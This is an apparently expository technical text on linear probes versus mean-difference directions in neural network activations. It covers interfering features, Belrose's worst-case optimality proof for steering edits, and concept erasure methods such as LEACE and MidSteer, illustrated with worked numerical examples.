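The gap between filter and pattern also depends on the data and the classifier. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the examples in the earlier paper had weak signals. They split a recording from 38 electrodes in a resting patient's brain into trials, assigned the trials to two imaginary conditions and added an artificial signal to one condition. They varied the signal's strength and the number of electrodes that received it. Electrodes without the signal seldom ranked among the ten with the highest weights, especially when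 the signal was strong and widespread. The average cosine between a support vector machine's weights and the true signal was 0.66 for single time points and 0.84 after averaging over each electrode.

This result probably depends on the type of classifier. Making δ longer doesn't change the direction of Σ⁻¹δ, so a stronger signal would not bring a discriminant closer to the pattern. A support vector machine instead maximizes the margin between the classes. When the gap between the classes is much larger than the spread within them, the direction that maximizes the margin is nearly the direction of the gap.

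### Truth and an interfering feature

The same reasoning applies to the tilted probe in *The Geometry of Truth*. The hypothetical activations there have the form

x = tθ_t + fθ_f + ε

where t is how true a statement is, θ_t is the direction along which the model stores truth, and f is some other feature with its own direction θ_f. The two directions are not perpendicular. Marks and Tegmark expect this to be typical because of the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions, which leaves no room for all the directions to be at right angles.

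Suppose first that f varies independently of truth. The average of f is then the same for true and false statements, its contribution drops out when we subtract the means, and δ is an exact multiple of θ_t. For the probe, we can calculate the size of the tilt. Let both directions have length one, let c be the cosine of the angle between them, let f have variance s², and let the remaining noise have variance σ² in every direction. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

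w ∝ θ_t − c · s²/(s² + σ²) · θ_f

The probe thus subtracts a portion of θ_f. It subtracts nothing if the directions are perpendicular or if f never varies. If the remaining noise is negligible, it subtracts c times θ_f, which makes w perpendicular to θ_f.

For example, let θ_t = (1, 0) and θ_f = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.6. Without further noise, w points along (0.64, −0.48), 37 degrees away from θ_t. The probe is the better detector because a change in f doesn't affect its score, whereas a score based on δ rises by 0.6 for every unit of f. As a steering vector, however, (0.64, −0.48) equals θ_t − 0.6θ_f, so adding it to an activation raises t by one and also lowers f by 0.6. If f were the formality of the text, an attempt to make the model treat a statement as true would also make the statement less formal in the model's representation.

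In two dimensions, the direction of a linear regression's weights can be enough to work out the direction of the interfering part of the data, but not that of the signal. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) calls the interfering part the distractor, and gives an example with the signal along (1, 0) and the distractor along (1, 1). A linear regression that recovers the signal has weights (1, −1). These weights must stay perpendicular to the distractor, so they rotate when it does, while rotating the signal changes only their length or sign.

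The probe's correction also applies only to data where the same features interfere. Marks and Tegmark therefore multiply by Σ⁻¹ only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements, and otherwise use δ alone.

Filters and patterns both occur inside sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present in the activation, so its weights are filters. The decoder adds the directions together, so its vectors are patterns. Fel and colleagues note that the two coincide only if the dictionary's directions are perpendicular. In trained autoencoders, encoder weights tilt away from features that often occur with their own, while decoder vectors do not. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder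 to specify its direction.

### When the interfering feature is correlated with truth

The mean difference was exact in the toy case because f had nothing to do with truth. In real datasets, true statements often differ from false ones in other ways too, for instance in being more familiar. Keep the same two directions, and let the average of t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Now let the average of f be 0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, so that

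δ = 2θ_t + θ_f

The mean difference now contains half a unit of f for every unit of t. Its direction, (2.6, 0.8), is 17 degrees from θ_t. The amount of noise in t or f does not affect this angle.

The direction the probe learns depends strongly on the noise. The probe's score is (w·θ_t)t + (w·θ_f)f, and in two dimensions w can be chosen to give t and f any pair of weights. If t and f vary independently within each class and there is no other noise, the probe is equivalent to a discriminant analysis on t and f, which weights each feature by its gap divided by its variance.

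When t is noisy and f is not, the probe relies mostly on f. Suppose the within-class standard deviations are 2 for t and 0.5 for f. The weights are then 2/4 = 0.5 on t and 1/0.25 = 4 on f. The vector that produces these weights is (0.5, 4.6), which is 84 degrees from the truth direction. A step along this vector lowers t by about half a unit for every unit it raises f. Steering with this probe would therefore make the activation less true while raising the probe's score.

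When t is easy to read, the probe puts almost all its weight on t. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for t and 1 for f, the weights are 2/0.01 = 200 on t and 1 on f. The probe therefore identifies which of the two correlated features determines the label. The mean difference cannot do this, because it includes everything that differs on average between the classes.

The table gives the results for all three situations. The last column gives the results for the same detectors on new data in which the link between f and truth is reversed, so that f is higher for false statements. Each pair of numbers lists the probe first and the mean difference second.

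| Situation | Spread of t and f | Angle to θ_t | AUROC | AUROC with the link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f unrelated to truth | 0.5 and 1 | 37°, 0° | 1.00, 0.96 | no link to reverse |
| f correlated, t noisy | 2 and 0.5 | 84°, 17° | 0.94, 0.84 | 0.17, 0.66 |
| f correlated, t clean | 0.1 and 1 | 37°, 17° | 1.00, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.83 |

With a clean t, the probe still detects truth perfectly after the reversal, while the mean difference drops to 0.83. With a noisy t, the probe falls far below chance because it mostly detected f.

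In the clean case the probe responds only to truth, but steering along its weight vector w also changes f. Because θ_t and θ_f are not perpendicular, a step along w that raises t by one lowers f by 0.6. A step along δ that raises t by one raises f by 0.5. If θ_t and θ_f were perpendicular, the probe would point almost exactly along θ_t, and the mean difference would be 27 degrees off. The probe would then be better for steering as well as for detection, so a mean difference computed from correlated data should not be preferred by default.

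Turning the probe into a pattern doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying w by the covariance returns δ, which still includes the contribution of f, because the probe's score is correlated with f. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern for one brain process will also highlight channels that belong to any process correlated with it. They don't regard this as an error, since the correlation is real. But such a pattern doesn't suit someone who wants to change one concept and leave alone another that is correlated with it in the training sentences.

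### Balanced and paired data

The remedy is to balance the dataset so that it contains equal numbers of true statements with high f, true statements with low f, false statements with high f and false statements with low f. The average of f is then the same for both classes, so θ_f drops out of the mean difference and δ points along θ_t again.

Balancing also stops the probe from using f to predict the label. In the example with a noisy t, this lowers the probe's AUROC from 0.94 to 0.76. The higher figure mostly measured how well f predicted the label.

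Marks and Tegmark balance their data by adding negated sentences. One of their datasets consists of sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false, and another contains the same sentences with "not" inserted. A model may represent how closely a city and a country are associated, which correlates with truth in the first dataset and with falsehood in the second. Similarly, the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a sentence has a correlation of 0.85 with truth in the first dataset and −0.63 in the second. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Such features contribute to the mean difference with opposite signs in the two datasets, so their contributions largely cancel when the datasets are combined.

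Plots of real activations suggest that such features can dominate. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and of the corresponding sentences with "smaller". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true sentences is roughly reversed between the two kinds. Mean differences computed from each kind alone would therefore point in roughly opposite directions, and at most one of them could point towards truth. In the 70B model, true and false sentences of both kinds separate along a common direction, so the same training data can give a contaminated direction in one model and a much better one in another.

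Less obvious correlations can also affect the mean difference. For example, if true statements mentioned China more often than false ones, the mean difference would contain a component for the word "China". Marks and Tegmark avoided this by drawing the countries in false statements with the same frequencies as those in true statements. They also found that probes work better on other datasets when trained on statements together with their opposites.

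Paired data consists of two versions of the same example that differ only in the concept. Subtracting one version's activation from the other's removes everything they have in common, including features nobody thought of. Fel and colleagues did this with a network trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds. All landbirds in the training photographs appeared on land and all waterbirds on water, so the background direction could not be separated from the bird direction using those photographs alone. They pasted 64 birds onto both kinds of background and averaged the differences in activation between the two images in each pair. Both images showed the same bird, so the average reflected only the change of background.

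As Fel and colleagues point out, the concept has to vary independently only in the data used to estimate the direction, even if it is perfectly confounded everywhere else. But pairs of examples control only for the features they hold constant. Inserting "not" into a sentence reverses its truth value and also adds a negation. The average difference between true plain sentences and their false negations would therefore contain a component for negation, unless the dataset also had false plain sentences with true negations.

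### Tests in image networks

In a trained network the right direction is usually unknown, so Kindermans and colleagues tested candidate directions indirectly, using the neurons of VGG-16, a network that classifies photographs. Each neuron has a weight vector w and computes y = w·x from its inputs x. A candidate direction for what the neuron responds to gives an estimate of the signal part of x. If the estimate is good, a linear predictor should not be able to recover y from what is left after subtracting this estimate from x. Their quality measure is one minus the highest correlation with y that such a predictor achieves.

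They fitted the candidate directions on half of the training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the predictors on the other half. They then measured the result on 50,000 further images. The neuron's own weights did reasonably well in the first layer, but in higher layers they were hardly better than random directions. Patterns, computed as the covariance of x with y divided by the variance of y, did much better. This advantage is partly built in, because the formula for a pattern is the one that removes the correlation between y and the remainder. The weights' poor result is more informative, because they would have matched the pattern and done just as well if the neuron's inputs had been uncorrelated and equally variable.

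In a second test, Kindermans and colleagues used the directions to compute heat maps of the image regions that matter for a classification. They then blanked out small patches in order of their importance on the heat map and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its answer fell. Heat maps from the linear patterns performed worse than those from the weights. A version with separate patterns for positive and negative outputs of each neuron performed best by a large margin. The network sets negative outputs to zero, so a neuron needs to filter out distractors only when its output is positive, and a single pattern mixes the two cases.

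In *Navigating Neural Space* (2022, later version 2025), Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues test directions for whole concepts instead of single neurons. Vision researchers call such a direction a concept activation vector and usually take it from the weights of a linear classifier. Pahde and colleagues propose using the pattern instead, which is the mean difference when the concept is either present or absent.

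The first examples use artificial data in two dimensions, where the concept lies along the horizontal axis. Adding a slanted distractor turns the classifier's weights away from that axis but leaves the pattern aligned with it. Multiplying all horizontal values by 1,000 also turns the weights away from it. With unlimited data, this rescaling would not turn the weights, because the vertical axis is uncorrelated with the horizontal one and shows no gap between the classes. But the rescaling multiplies the horizontal gap by 1,000 and the horizontal variance by a million, so the weight on the horizontal axis shrinks by a factor of 1,000. If the original gap was 1, a chance gap of only 0.001 on the vertical axis then gives both axes the same weight.

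For tests in real networks, they add known concepts to images. They stamp a date on some pictures of skin cancer, brighten some X-rays of hands, and generate cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part. They then run the same image through the network with and without the concept and take the difference between the two activations as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and on all three datasets, the pattern has a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine do, but the weights separate the images better. The comparison favors a mean difference because the true direction is also computed as a difference between activations.

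The directions also lead to different conclusions about what a network relies on. A common test measures the share of images for which moving the activation slightly along the concept direction would increase the network's output. A share of 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent influence. In the bird dataset, a network can recognise each class only by its defining part, so the share should be as far from 0.5 as possible. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, patterns gave the maximum distance of 0.5, while classifier weights gave a smaller distance. In ResNet-18, every method gave the maximum.

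Finally, Pahde and colleagues use the directions to make a network rely less on an unwanted concept, such as the date stamp. They retrain the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that concept. In VGG-16, the share of the heat map that fell on the stamp dropped from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, and to between 0.54 and 0.60 with the weights of four types of linear classifier. In ResNet-18, accuracy on skin images that all carried the stamp rose from 0.54 to 0.73 with the pattern and to at most 0.60 with the weights. However, the pattern also reduced accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76.

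The brightened X-rays were an exception. ResNet-18's accuracy on them was 0.74 with logistic regression weights but only 0.67 with the pattern. Pahde and colleagues suspect that other useful signals are correlated with the direction they penalised. They had brightened only images from one age group, so the difference between bright and ordinary images could easily have included signs of age, which the network needs for its task.

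## The proof that editing along the mean difference is worst-case optimal

Nobody knows in advance how the later layers of a real model extract a concept from its activations, so Nora Belrose considered which edit works best in the worst case, when the model extracts the concept in the way least favourable to the edit. In a 2023 post on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, Belrose proved that under weak assumptions this edit is along the mean difference, whatever the covariance matrix. Belrose offered this as an explanation of why Marks and Tegmark could change a model's behaviour by adding multiples of δ.

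### Admissible predictors

Suppose the model reads the concept from an activation through a linear function:

η(x) = β·x + α

This function is the latent predictor, and its parameters β and α are unknown. If the concept is truth, η(x) is the degree to which the model treats the statement as true. Adding a vector v to the activation changes η by β·v, whatever the value of x. The edit therefore moves η in the intended direction if β·v is positive.

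The researcher has only labelled examples, and the labels may not match what the model computes. They may contain human misconceptions, or the model may represent a related concept, such as whether most people would agree with a statement. Belrose therefore assumes only that the latent predictor does better than a constant at predicting the labels.

"Better" here means a lower average loss. Under the logistic loss, an example with score s has a loss of log(1 + e^(−s)) if it has the concept and log(1 + e^s) if it doesn't. A constant predictor gives every example the same score. If the classes are equally large, the best constant is zero, which assigns every example a probability of one half and has an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A linear predictor is admissible if its average loss is strictly lower than that of the best constant, so in this case a loss of 0.68 would be enough.

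The proofs require the loss to be convex and monotonic. A loss is monotonic if a higher score never increases it on an example with the concept and never reduces it on an example without the concept. The usual losses for training classifiers have both properties.

### Theorem 1: the sign is always right

The first theorem is that β·δ > 0 for every admissible predictor. Here β·δ is m₁ − m₀, the gap between the average scores of the two classes. If it were zero or negative, the overall average score m would satisfy m₁ ≤ m ≤ m₀.

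The proof replaces the scores with simpler ones in two steps, neither of which can increase the loss. In the first, every example gets the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality guarantees that the average loss is at least the loss at the average score. For instance, two true statements with scores of 3 and −1 have losses of 0.05 and 1.31, which average 0.68, while the loss at their average score of 1 is 0.31.

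The second step gives every example the overall average m. For examples with the concept, the score goes up or stays the same, and for the others it goes down or stays the same, so by monotonicity the loss can't increase. The result is a constant predictor, so the original predictor was no better than some constant, which contradicts the assumption that it is admissible.

The same argument works on a finite dataset. If δ is the mean difference in the training examples, the theorem covers every β that outperforms a constant predictor on those examples.

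The theorem needs the convexity requirement because it would be false if "better than a constant" meant higher accuracy. Suppose every negative example scores −1, while 90% of the positive examples score 1 and the other 10% score −20. A threshold at zero classifies 95% of a balanced dataset correctly, and the AUROC is 0.9. But the positive average is −1.1, so β·δ is −0.1, and adding δ would lower the score. A few extreme activations can make β·δ negative in this way. This can't happen with Gaussian classes, where an AUROC above 0.5 requires a positive β·δ.

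### Theorem 2: nearly the whole half-space counts

The second theorem is a converse. If β·δ > 0, we can choose a scale c > 0 and an offset α so that the predictor cβ·x + α is admissible.

For the logistic loss, this takes one derivative. Start from the best constant, which predicts the share p of examples with the concept, and give β a very small weight c. At c = 0, the average loss changes at the rate

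−p(1 − p)(β·δ)

This is negative, so a small enough c brings the loss below that of the constant.

Belrose states the theorem for all convex monotonic losses, which is slightly too general. The proof only works if the loss has a well-defined, non-zero slope at the best constant. The hinge loss, used in support vector machines, has a corner there if one class is larger than the other. For example, suppose 90% of the examples have the concept and the scores are Gaussian, with class means a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Then β·δ is positive, but no choice of c and α gives a lower hinge loss than the constant. Theorem 1 still holds in this case.

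### Theorem 3: every other direction can fail

An edit of fixed length a > 0 moves x to x + au, where u is a unit vector, and changes the latent predictor by a(β·u). The third theorem is that, among all unit vectors u, the normalized mean difference δ/|δ| has the best worst-case effect over all admissible predictors.

To prove it, Belrose splits β into a part along δ and a part perpendicular to it, β = bδ + β⊥. Theorem 1 makes b positive, but places no restriction on β⊥. The effect of an edit along u is

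β·u = b(δ·u) + β⊥·u

If u has any component perpendicular to δ, some admissible β has a perpendicular part that points opposite to this component and is large enough for the second term to outweigh the first. If u points along δ, the second term is zero for every β.

The vectors β with β·δ > 0 form a half-space, bounded by the plane perpendicular to δ. If we tilt the edit 10 degrees away from δ, a predictor that lies 85 degrees from δ on the other side is still in the half-space, but it is now 95 degrees from the edit, so the edit has a negative effect on it. Any tilt, however small, has a negative effect on some predictor in the half-space. δ is therefore the only direction that has a positive inner product with every vector in the half-space.

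### When steering with the probe backfires

The two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues shows what can go wrong with a probe. There the mean difference is (3, 0), and the best probe direction is w = (1, 2), because the second channel helps to cancel noise in the first. Suppose that the model's own predictor is β = (1, −3). Then

β·δ = 3, but β·w = 1 − 6 = −5

Adding w to an activation raises the probe's score by 5 and lowers the model's reading by 5.

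This β is admissible as it stands, with an average logistic loss of about 0.49, but it is a poor way to read the concept. It adds to the noise in the first channel instead of subtracting it, and it misclassifies 23% of the examples, compared with 7% for the first channel alone. The table compares it with three other predictors. The last two columns give the change in the model's reading when the activation moves by one unit of length.

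| Latent predictor β | AUROC of β | Edit along δ | Edit along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | +1 | +2.24 |
| (1, 0) | 0.98 | +1 | +0.45 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.97 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, −3) | 0.85 | +1 | −2.24 |

Steering along the probe direction w fails only if the predictor's second weight is less than −0.5 times its first, and every such predictor has an AUROC below 0.97. If the model's own predictor of the concept were nearly as accurate as the probe, steering along w would move its output in the right direction and might well have a larger effect than steering along δ. The argument for δ is therefore strongest if the model's predictor matches the labels only roughly.

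The worst case may include many predictors that no model uses. If β were equally likely to point anywhere in the half-space, the share of predictors that an edit pushes the wrong way would be the edit's angle to δ divided by 180 degrees, which is 35% for w in this example. But a trained model's predictor is unlikely to be a random vector. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random admissible β would typically be about 89 degrees from δ, so even an edit along the mean difference would hardly change its output. In the models that Sadeghi and Becker steered, a direction's effect largely followed its cosine with δ, with some exceptions, which suggests that their predictors were much closer to δ.

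### A sign without a size

The guarantee includes no minimum effect. If (1, −3) is admissible, so are (0.1, −0.3) and (0.01, −0.03), because mixing an admissible predictor with the best constant gives another admissible predictor. For these three, β·δ is 3, 0.3 and 0.03. An edit along δ moves every admissible predictor the right way, but it moves some by arbitrarily small amounts, so its worst-case effect over all admissible predictors is zero.

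The published proof also has a problem with the scale of β. To show that other directions fail, Belrose lets the perpendicular part of β become arbitrarily large, which would make the worst case infinitely bad. But if a predictor makes mistakes, its loss on them grows in proportion to the length of β, so it stops being admissible once β is long enough. In the example, (3, −9) already has a loss of about 0.91, so it no longer beats the constant predictor.

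The theorem still holds because its proof doesn't require large predictors. For any direction other than δ, it is enough that the effect is negative for one β in the half-space. By Theorem 2, we can shrink this β until it is admissible, and shrinking doesn't change the sign of the effect. The worst case is therefore negative for every other direction and zero for δ, so δ is still worst-case optimal, though by a finite margin.

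A stronger assumption gives a minimum effect. Suppose that the classes are equally large and that the latent predictor has an average logistic loss of at most ℓ, where ℓ is below log 2. The Jensen step from Theorem 1 then gives

β·δ ≥ −2 log(e^ℓ − 1)

With a loss of 0.5, adding δ raises η by at least 0.87, and with a loss of 0.3 by at least 2.1.

Under this stronger assumption, δ is generally no longer the best edit of its length. The vectors β that achieve a loss of at most ℓ form a convex set that doesn't contain zero. Let β* be the shortest of them. Every other β in the set satisfies β·β* ≥ |β*|², since otherwise a small move from β* towards β would give a shorter vector that is still in the set. A unit edit along β* therefore has an effect of at least |β*| on every predictor in the set. No unit edit can guarantee a larger effect, because none has an effect larger than |β*| on β* itself.

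Logistic regression with a ridge penalty finds the shortest weight vector with a given loss. In the two-channel example, this vector points along (0.15 + k, 0.30), where k is zero if we assume the lowest possible loss and grows as we weaken that assumption. The safest edit therefore moves from the probe direction (1, 2) towards the mean difference as we assume less about how well the model's reading fits the labels.

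This would be hard to use in practice, because nobody has measured the latent predictor's loss. The predictor's scale is also arbitrary, since nothing requires a model to represent truth as log-odds for a researcher's labels.

### Correlated features and curved readings

The theorems apply to every linear predictor that predicts the labels better than a constant, including predictors of other features. In the earlier example where truth is correlated with an interfering feature f, linear predictors of truth and of f are both admissible if suitably scaled, because both help to predict the labels. Theorem 1 therefore guarantees that the edit has a side effect on every other linearly read feature that is higher on average in the examples with the concept.

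The proof also assumes that the reading is linear, so an edit has the same effect on every input. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that the mean difference shifts behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, which is evidence against this assumption. The paper attributes these shifts to curvature, the rate at which the effect of a push changes as the push gets longer. For example, if pushing an activation by a distance a changes the reading by a − 2a², then a push shorter than 0.5 raises the reading, a push of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a longer push lowers it.

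In tests on three model families, removing the high-curvature directions from a steering vector barely changed the vector (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974) but typically reduced the curvature along it by a factor of four. Steering along the high-curvature directions themselves reversed the intended behaviour in every condition. A small component of the mean difference can therefore do a lot of harm, which any linear predictor would rule out.

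A guarantee about the sign of η does not help choose the steering strength. Even if the reading is linear, the output depends on it through further steps. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses this in a simplified model of a trained network. Subtracting the steering vector with increasing strength steadily lowers the probabilities of the target tokens. Most other tokens become more likely up to some strength and less likely after that.

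### If the predictor is known

δ remains the worst-case optimal edit under any definition of unit length, because β·δ is the same in all coordinates and every other direction still changes some admissible predictor's output the wrong way.

Belrose points out that the problem is trivial if β is known, because the unit edit with the largest effect lies along β. In the example, one unit along (1, −3) raises the reading by 3.16, about three times as much as one unit along δ. But this answer depends on how length is measured. If the size of an edit v is measured by vᵀGv for some matrix G, the most effective edit of a given size lies along G⁻¹β. Several papers from 2026 derive different optimal edits of this kind because they choose different G.

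Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, explain why ordinary length is a poor measure of an edit made just before the model's output. Two vectors of the same length can change the token probabilities by very different amounts, and a vector that raises the scores of all tokens equally doesn't change them at all. They therefore measure an edit by how much it changes the output distribution. *FishBack* (2026) uses a similar measure for activations inside the model and obtains the edit G⁻¹β (with a substitute for the inverse if G has none). This edit lies along β for every β only if G weights all directions equally.

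Park and colleagues prove a version that also holds for large edits at the last layer. Among all activations with a given probe score, they look for the one whose output distribution diverges least from the original. Its average output vector, the probability-weighted mean of the model's token vectors, equals the original average plus a multiple of β. For a small step, this means multiplying β by the inverse covariance of those token vectors. They assume that β is given, and they note that a probe may stop tracking the concept once an edit leaves the range of the probe's training data. In their experiments, adding the mean difference often did well too. For several concepts it moved probability within pairs such as "father" and "mother" without much leaking to unrelated words, although the ranking of the words could still shift considerably.

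The activations themselves can also define the penalty on an edit. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) aim to reach a given alignment with a target direction d while changing the alignment with all other features as little as possible. Nobody can list all the features, so they take G to be the average of xxᵀ over activations x from reference text. Their method also keeps the length of the activation fixed. Without that constraint, the edit with the smallest penalty would lie along G⁻¹d, which closely resembles a probe direction if d is the mean difference.

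The size of a push could equally well be measured relative to the natural variation of the activations, which would make G equal to Σ⁻¹. Then, even for a model that reads the concept with the ideal probe Σ⁻¹δ, the best edit would be ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ, the mean difference. The best edit therefore depends on how size is measured, since another reasonable measure turns a mean difference into something like a probe.

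### Optimality without a predictor

Other arguments for the mean difference do not depend on how the model reads the concept. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, a positive one with the desired behaviour and a negative one without it. They look for the vector that, when added to the negative activation of each pair, brings it closest to the positive one in average squared distance. For any data, this vector is the average of the differences, because the mean minimises average squared distance. *Representation Surgery* (2024) considers a wider range of edits, which may also stretch or rotate the activations of one class. Even among these edits, shifting all of that class's activations by δ gives it the same mean as the other class with the least squared change.

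These results need no assumption about β, but they are less closely tied to the model's behaviour. In the earlier example with a quiet axis, δ was (3, 0.3). An edit of (3, 0) would increase the average squared distance by only 0.09, but it would have no effect on a model that reads the concept only from the second axis. Matching the means is more directly useful for removing a concept than for steering. EleutherAI showed in a later post that when every example's label is known, a shift along δ is also the smallest change that hides the concept from all linear classifiers.

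## Erasing a concept, where the covariance is needed again

Researchers sometimes want to remove a concept from a model's activations instead of strengthening it. An employer may want a screening model to ignore gender, or a linguist may remove a grammatical feature to see which of the model's abilities suffer. Concept erasure means changing the activations so that no linear classifier can recover the concept from them. The edit has to move activations along the mean difference δ, and it disturbs them least if the probe direction Σ⁻¹δ determines how far each one moves.

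### When every linear classifier fails

A linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant if and only if the classes' mean activations differ. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove this in *LEACE* for convex losses and any number of classes. For two classes and the logistic loss, it follows from the theorems about steering. Every predictor that beats the best constant has β·δ > 0, which is impossible if δ is zero. If δ is not zero, a predictor with β equal to a suitable multiple of δ beats the best constant.

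The result applies to average loss but not to ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still have an AUROC different from 0.5 when the means are equal. A few extreme activations can cause this, just as they could make β·δ negative for an accurate predictor.

An affine edit multiplies the activation by a matrix P and adds a constant vector. It turns the gap δ into Pδ, so it erases the concept exactly when Pδ = 0.

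### Projecting out the probe direction

An obvious approach is to train a probe and remove the component of each activation along its weight vector. In the two-channel example of Haufe and colleagues, the gap is (3, 0) and the probe direction is (1, 2). The projection leaves

(3, 0) − (3/5)(1, 2) = (2.4, −1.2)

which is still 89% as long as the original gap. The old probe now gives every example the same score, but a new probe trained on the edited activations misclassifies only about 10% of them, compared with 1% before the edit.

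The share of the gap that remains is the sine of the angle between w and δ. At the angles Sadeghi and Becker measured in real activations, 89% to 97% of the gap would remain.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, repeats the step, training a probe on what is left and projecting out its weights each time, until the probes fail. In the two-channel example, the second round would remove the only remaining dimension. Belrose and colleagues ran 20 rounds on BERT, an older language model, to remove part of speech, which had 18 categories in their data. Making the 18 class means coincide requires removing only 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 of the model's 768, and a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

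### Whiten, project, unwhiten

After whitening, w and δ point in the same direction, so a single projection would be enough. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes use of this. It whitens the activations, finds their component along the whitened mean difference, converts that component back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. For two classes, the formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [w·(x − μ) / (w·δ)] δ, with w = Σ⁻¹δ

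where μ is the overall mean. The probe direction reads the activation, and the edit then moves it along the mean difference. The fraction in brackets averages 1 − p over examples with the concept and −p over the others, where p is the share of examples with the concept. Subtracting that multiple of δ therefore moves both class means to μ. (The published formula whitens with the total covariance T, but this changes only the length of w, which cancels.)

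Belrose and colleagues prove that no affine edit equalises the means with a smaller mean squared change than LEACE. For two classes, this follows from Fisher's problem. We write the edit as x − M(x − μ). It must remove the whole gap, so Mδ = δ, or mᵢ·δ = δᵢ for each row mᵢ of M. The edit changes coordinate i by mᵢ·(x − μ), whose variance is mᵢᵀTmᵢ. For each row, we therefore minimise the variance of the scores with the gap between the classes' average scores fixed. The solution is a multiple of T⁻¹δ, and hence of w. Choosing the multiples so that mᵢ·δ = δᵢ gives M = δwᵀ/(w·δ), which is LEACE.

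The rows don't interact, so the answer stays the same if we count a change in one coordinate more heavily than a change in another. The paper's proof covers every inner product. The best steering edit for a known β, by contrast, depends on how we measure the edit's size.

In the two-channel example, let the classes be equally large and centred on zero overall. The table compares LEACE with three other edits.

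| Edit | New activation | Gap left | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the probe direction | (0.8x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.2x₂) | (2.4, −1.2) | 0.53 |
| Project out δ | (0, x₂) | none | 3.27 |
| LEACE | (−2x₂, x₂) | none | 2.67 |
| Shift by the known label | (x₁ ∓ 1.5, x₂) | none | 2.25 |

Projecting out δ erases the concept, but it also removes everything else in the first channel. LEACE keeps −2x₂, the part of the first channel that is predictable from the second. Erasure therefore does not require the covariance, but using it limits the damage to the rest of the activations.

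### When the labels are known

The last row of the table is oracle LEACE, a variant by EleutherAI for cases where the researcher knows the label z of every example (1 with the concept, 0 without). The edit is

x − (z − p)δ

and contains no covariance matrix. LEACE has the same form, with the probe's rescaled score in place of z − p. It needs the covariance only because it has to estimate the label from the activation.

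Using the true label makes the edit smaller, but it can leak the label. Suppose one coordinate always holds a whole number and its average is 0.3 higher for positive examples than for negative ones. If the classes are the same size, oracle LEACE subtracts 0.15 from the positive examples and adds 0.15 to the negative ones, so the digits after the decimal point reveal the label to a nonlinear classifier. In preliminary experiments, EleutherAI found that networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. LEACE applies the same function to every example, so it can't add information about the label.

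### From erasing to switching

Erasure becomes a kind of steering if we subtract more than LEACE does. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the subtracted term by a strength. A strength of 1 erases the concept, while a strength of 2 reflects both class means through the overall mean, so they swap if the classes are equally large.

They also prove that a common recipe, projecting out the normalised mean difference, is the same as LEACE if the activations have mean zero and are white. Real activations generally satisfy neither condition, so the theorem does not justify the recipe for ordinary use.

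Reflection works in both directions, which is a drawback of its own. When Gaintseva and colleagues used the LEACE version to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, prompts for motorcycles no longer produced them reliably, and the score for how well those images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3. Their own method, MidSteer, again uses a covariance-corrected probe, but measures only the source concept. It then moves the activation along the difference between two vectors, the activations' covariance with the target label and their covariance with the source label. With MidSteer, the motorcycle score stayed at 70.7.

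They steered Llama-2-7B-chat from toxicity towards helpfulness and had another model rate, out of 10, how well the outputs preserved four unrelated concepts. At strength 5, the plain recipe lowered this rating from 8.46 to 3.11 and didn't reduce toxicity. The LEACE version kept the rating at 8.47 and lowered toxicity slightly, from 0.371 to 0.346, while MidSteer lowered it to 0.281. The plain recipe ignores both the mean and the covariance, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening. The correction also didn't help in every test. When they steered SDXL from violence to peace, the plain recipe reached a peace score of 96.5, compared with 54.5 for the LEACE version and 94.0 for MidSteer.

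### What other readers can still recover

Linear erasure may be enough if only a linear classifier uses the activations afterwards. Fel and colleagues trained such a classifier on a frozen network to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. In the training images, every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, and nobody else did. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group of patients was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. Erasing the drain from the activations closed most of this gap.

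Later layers of a deep network can make an erased concept linearly readable again. In their landbird and waterbird experiment, Fel and colleagues used LEACE to erase the background after the ninth block of DINOv2, an image network, and kept training the whole network. At that layer, the original background direction had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again.

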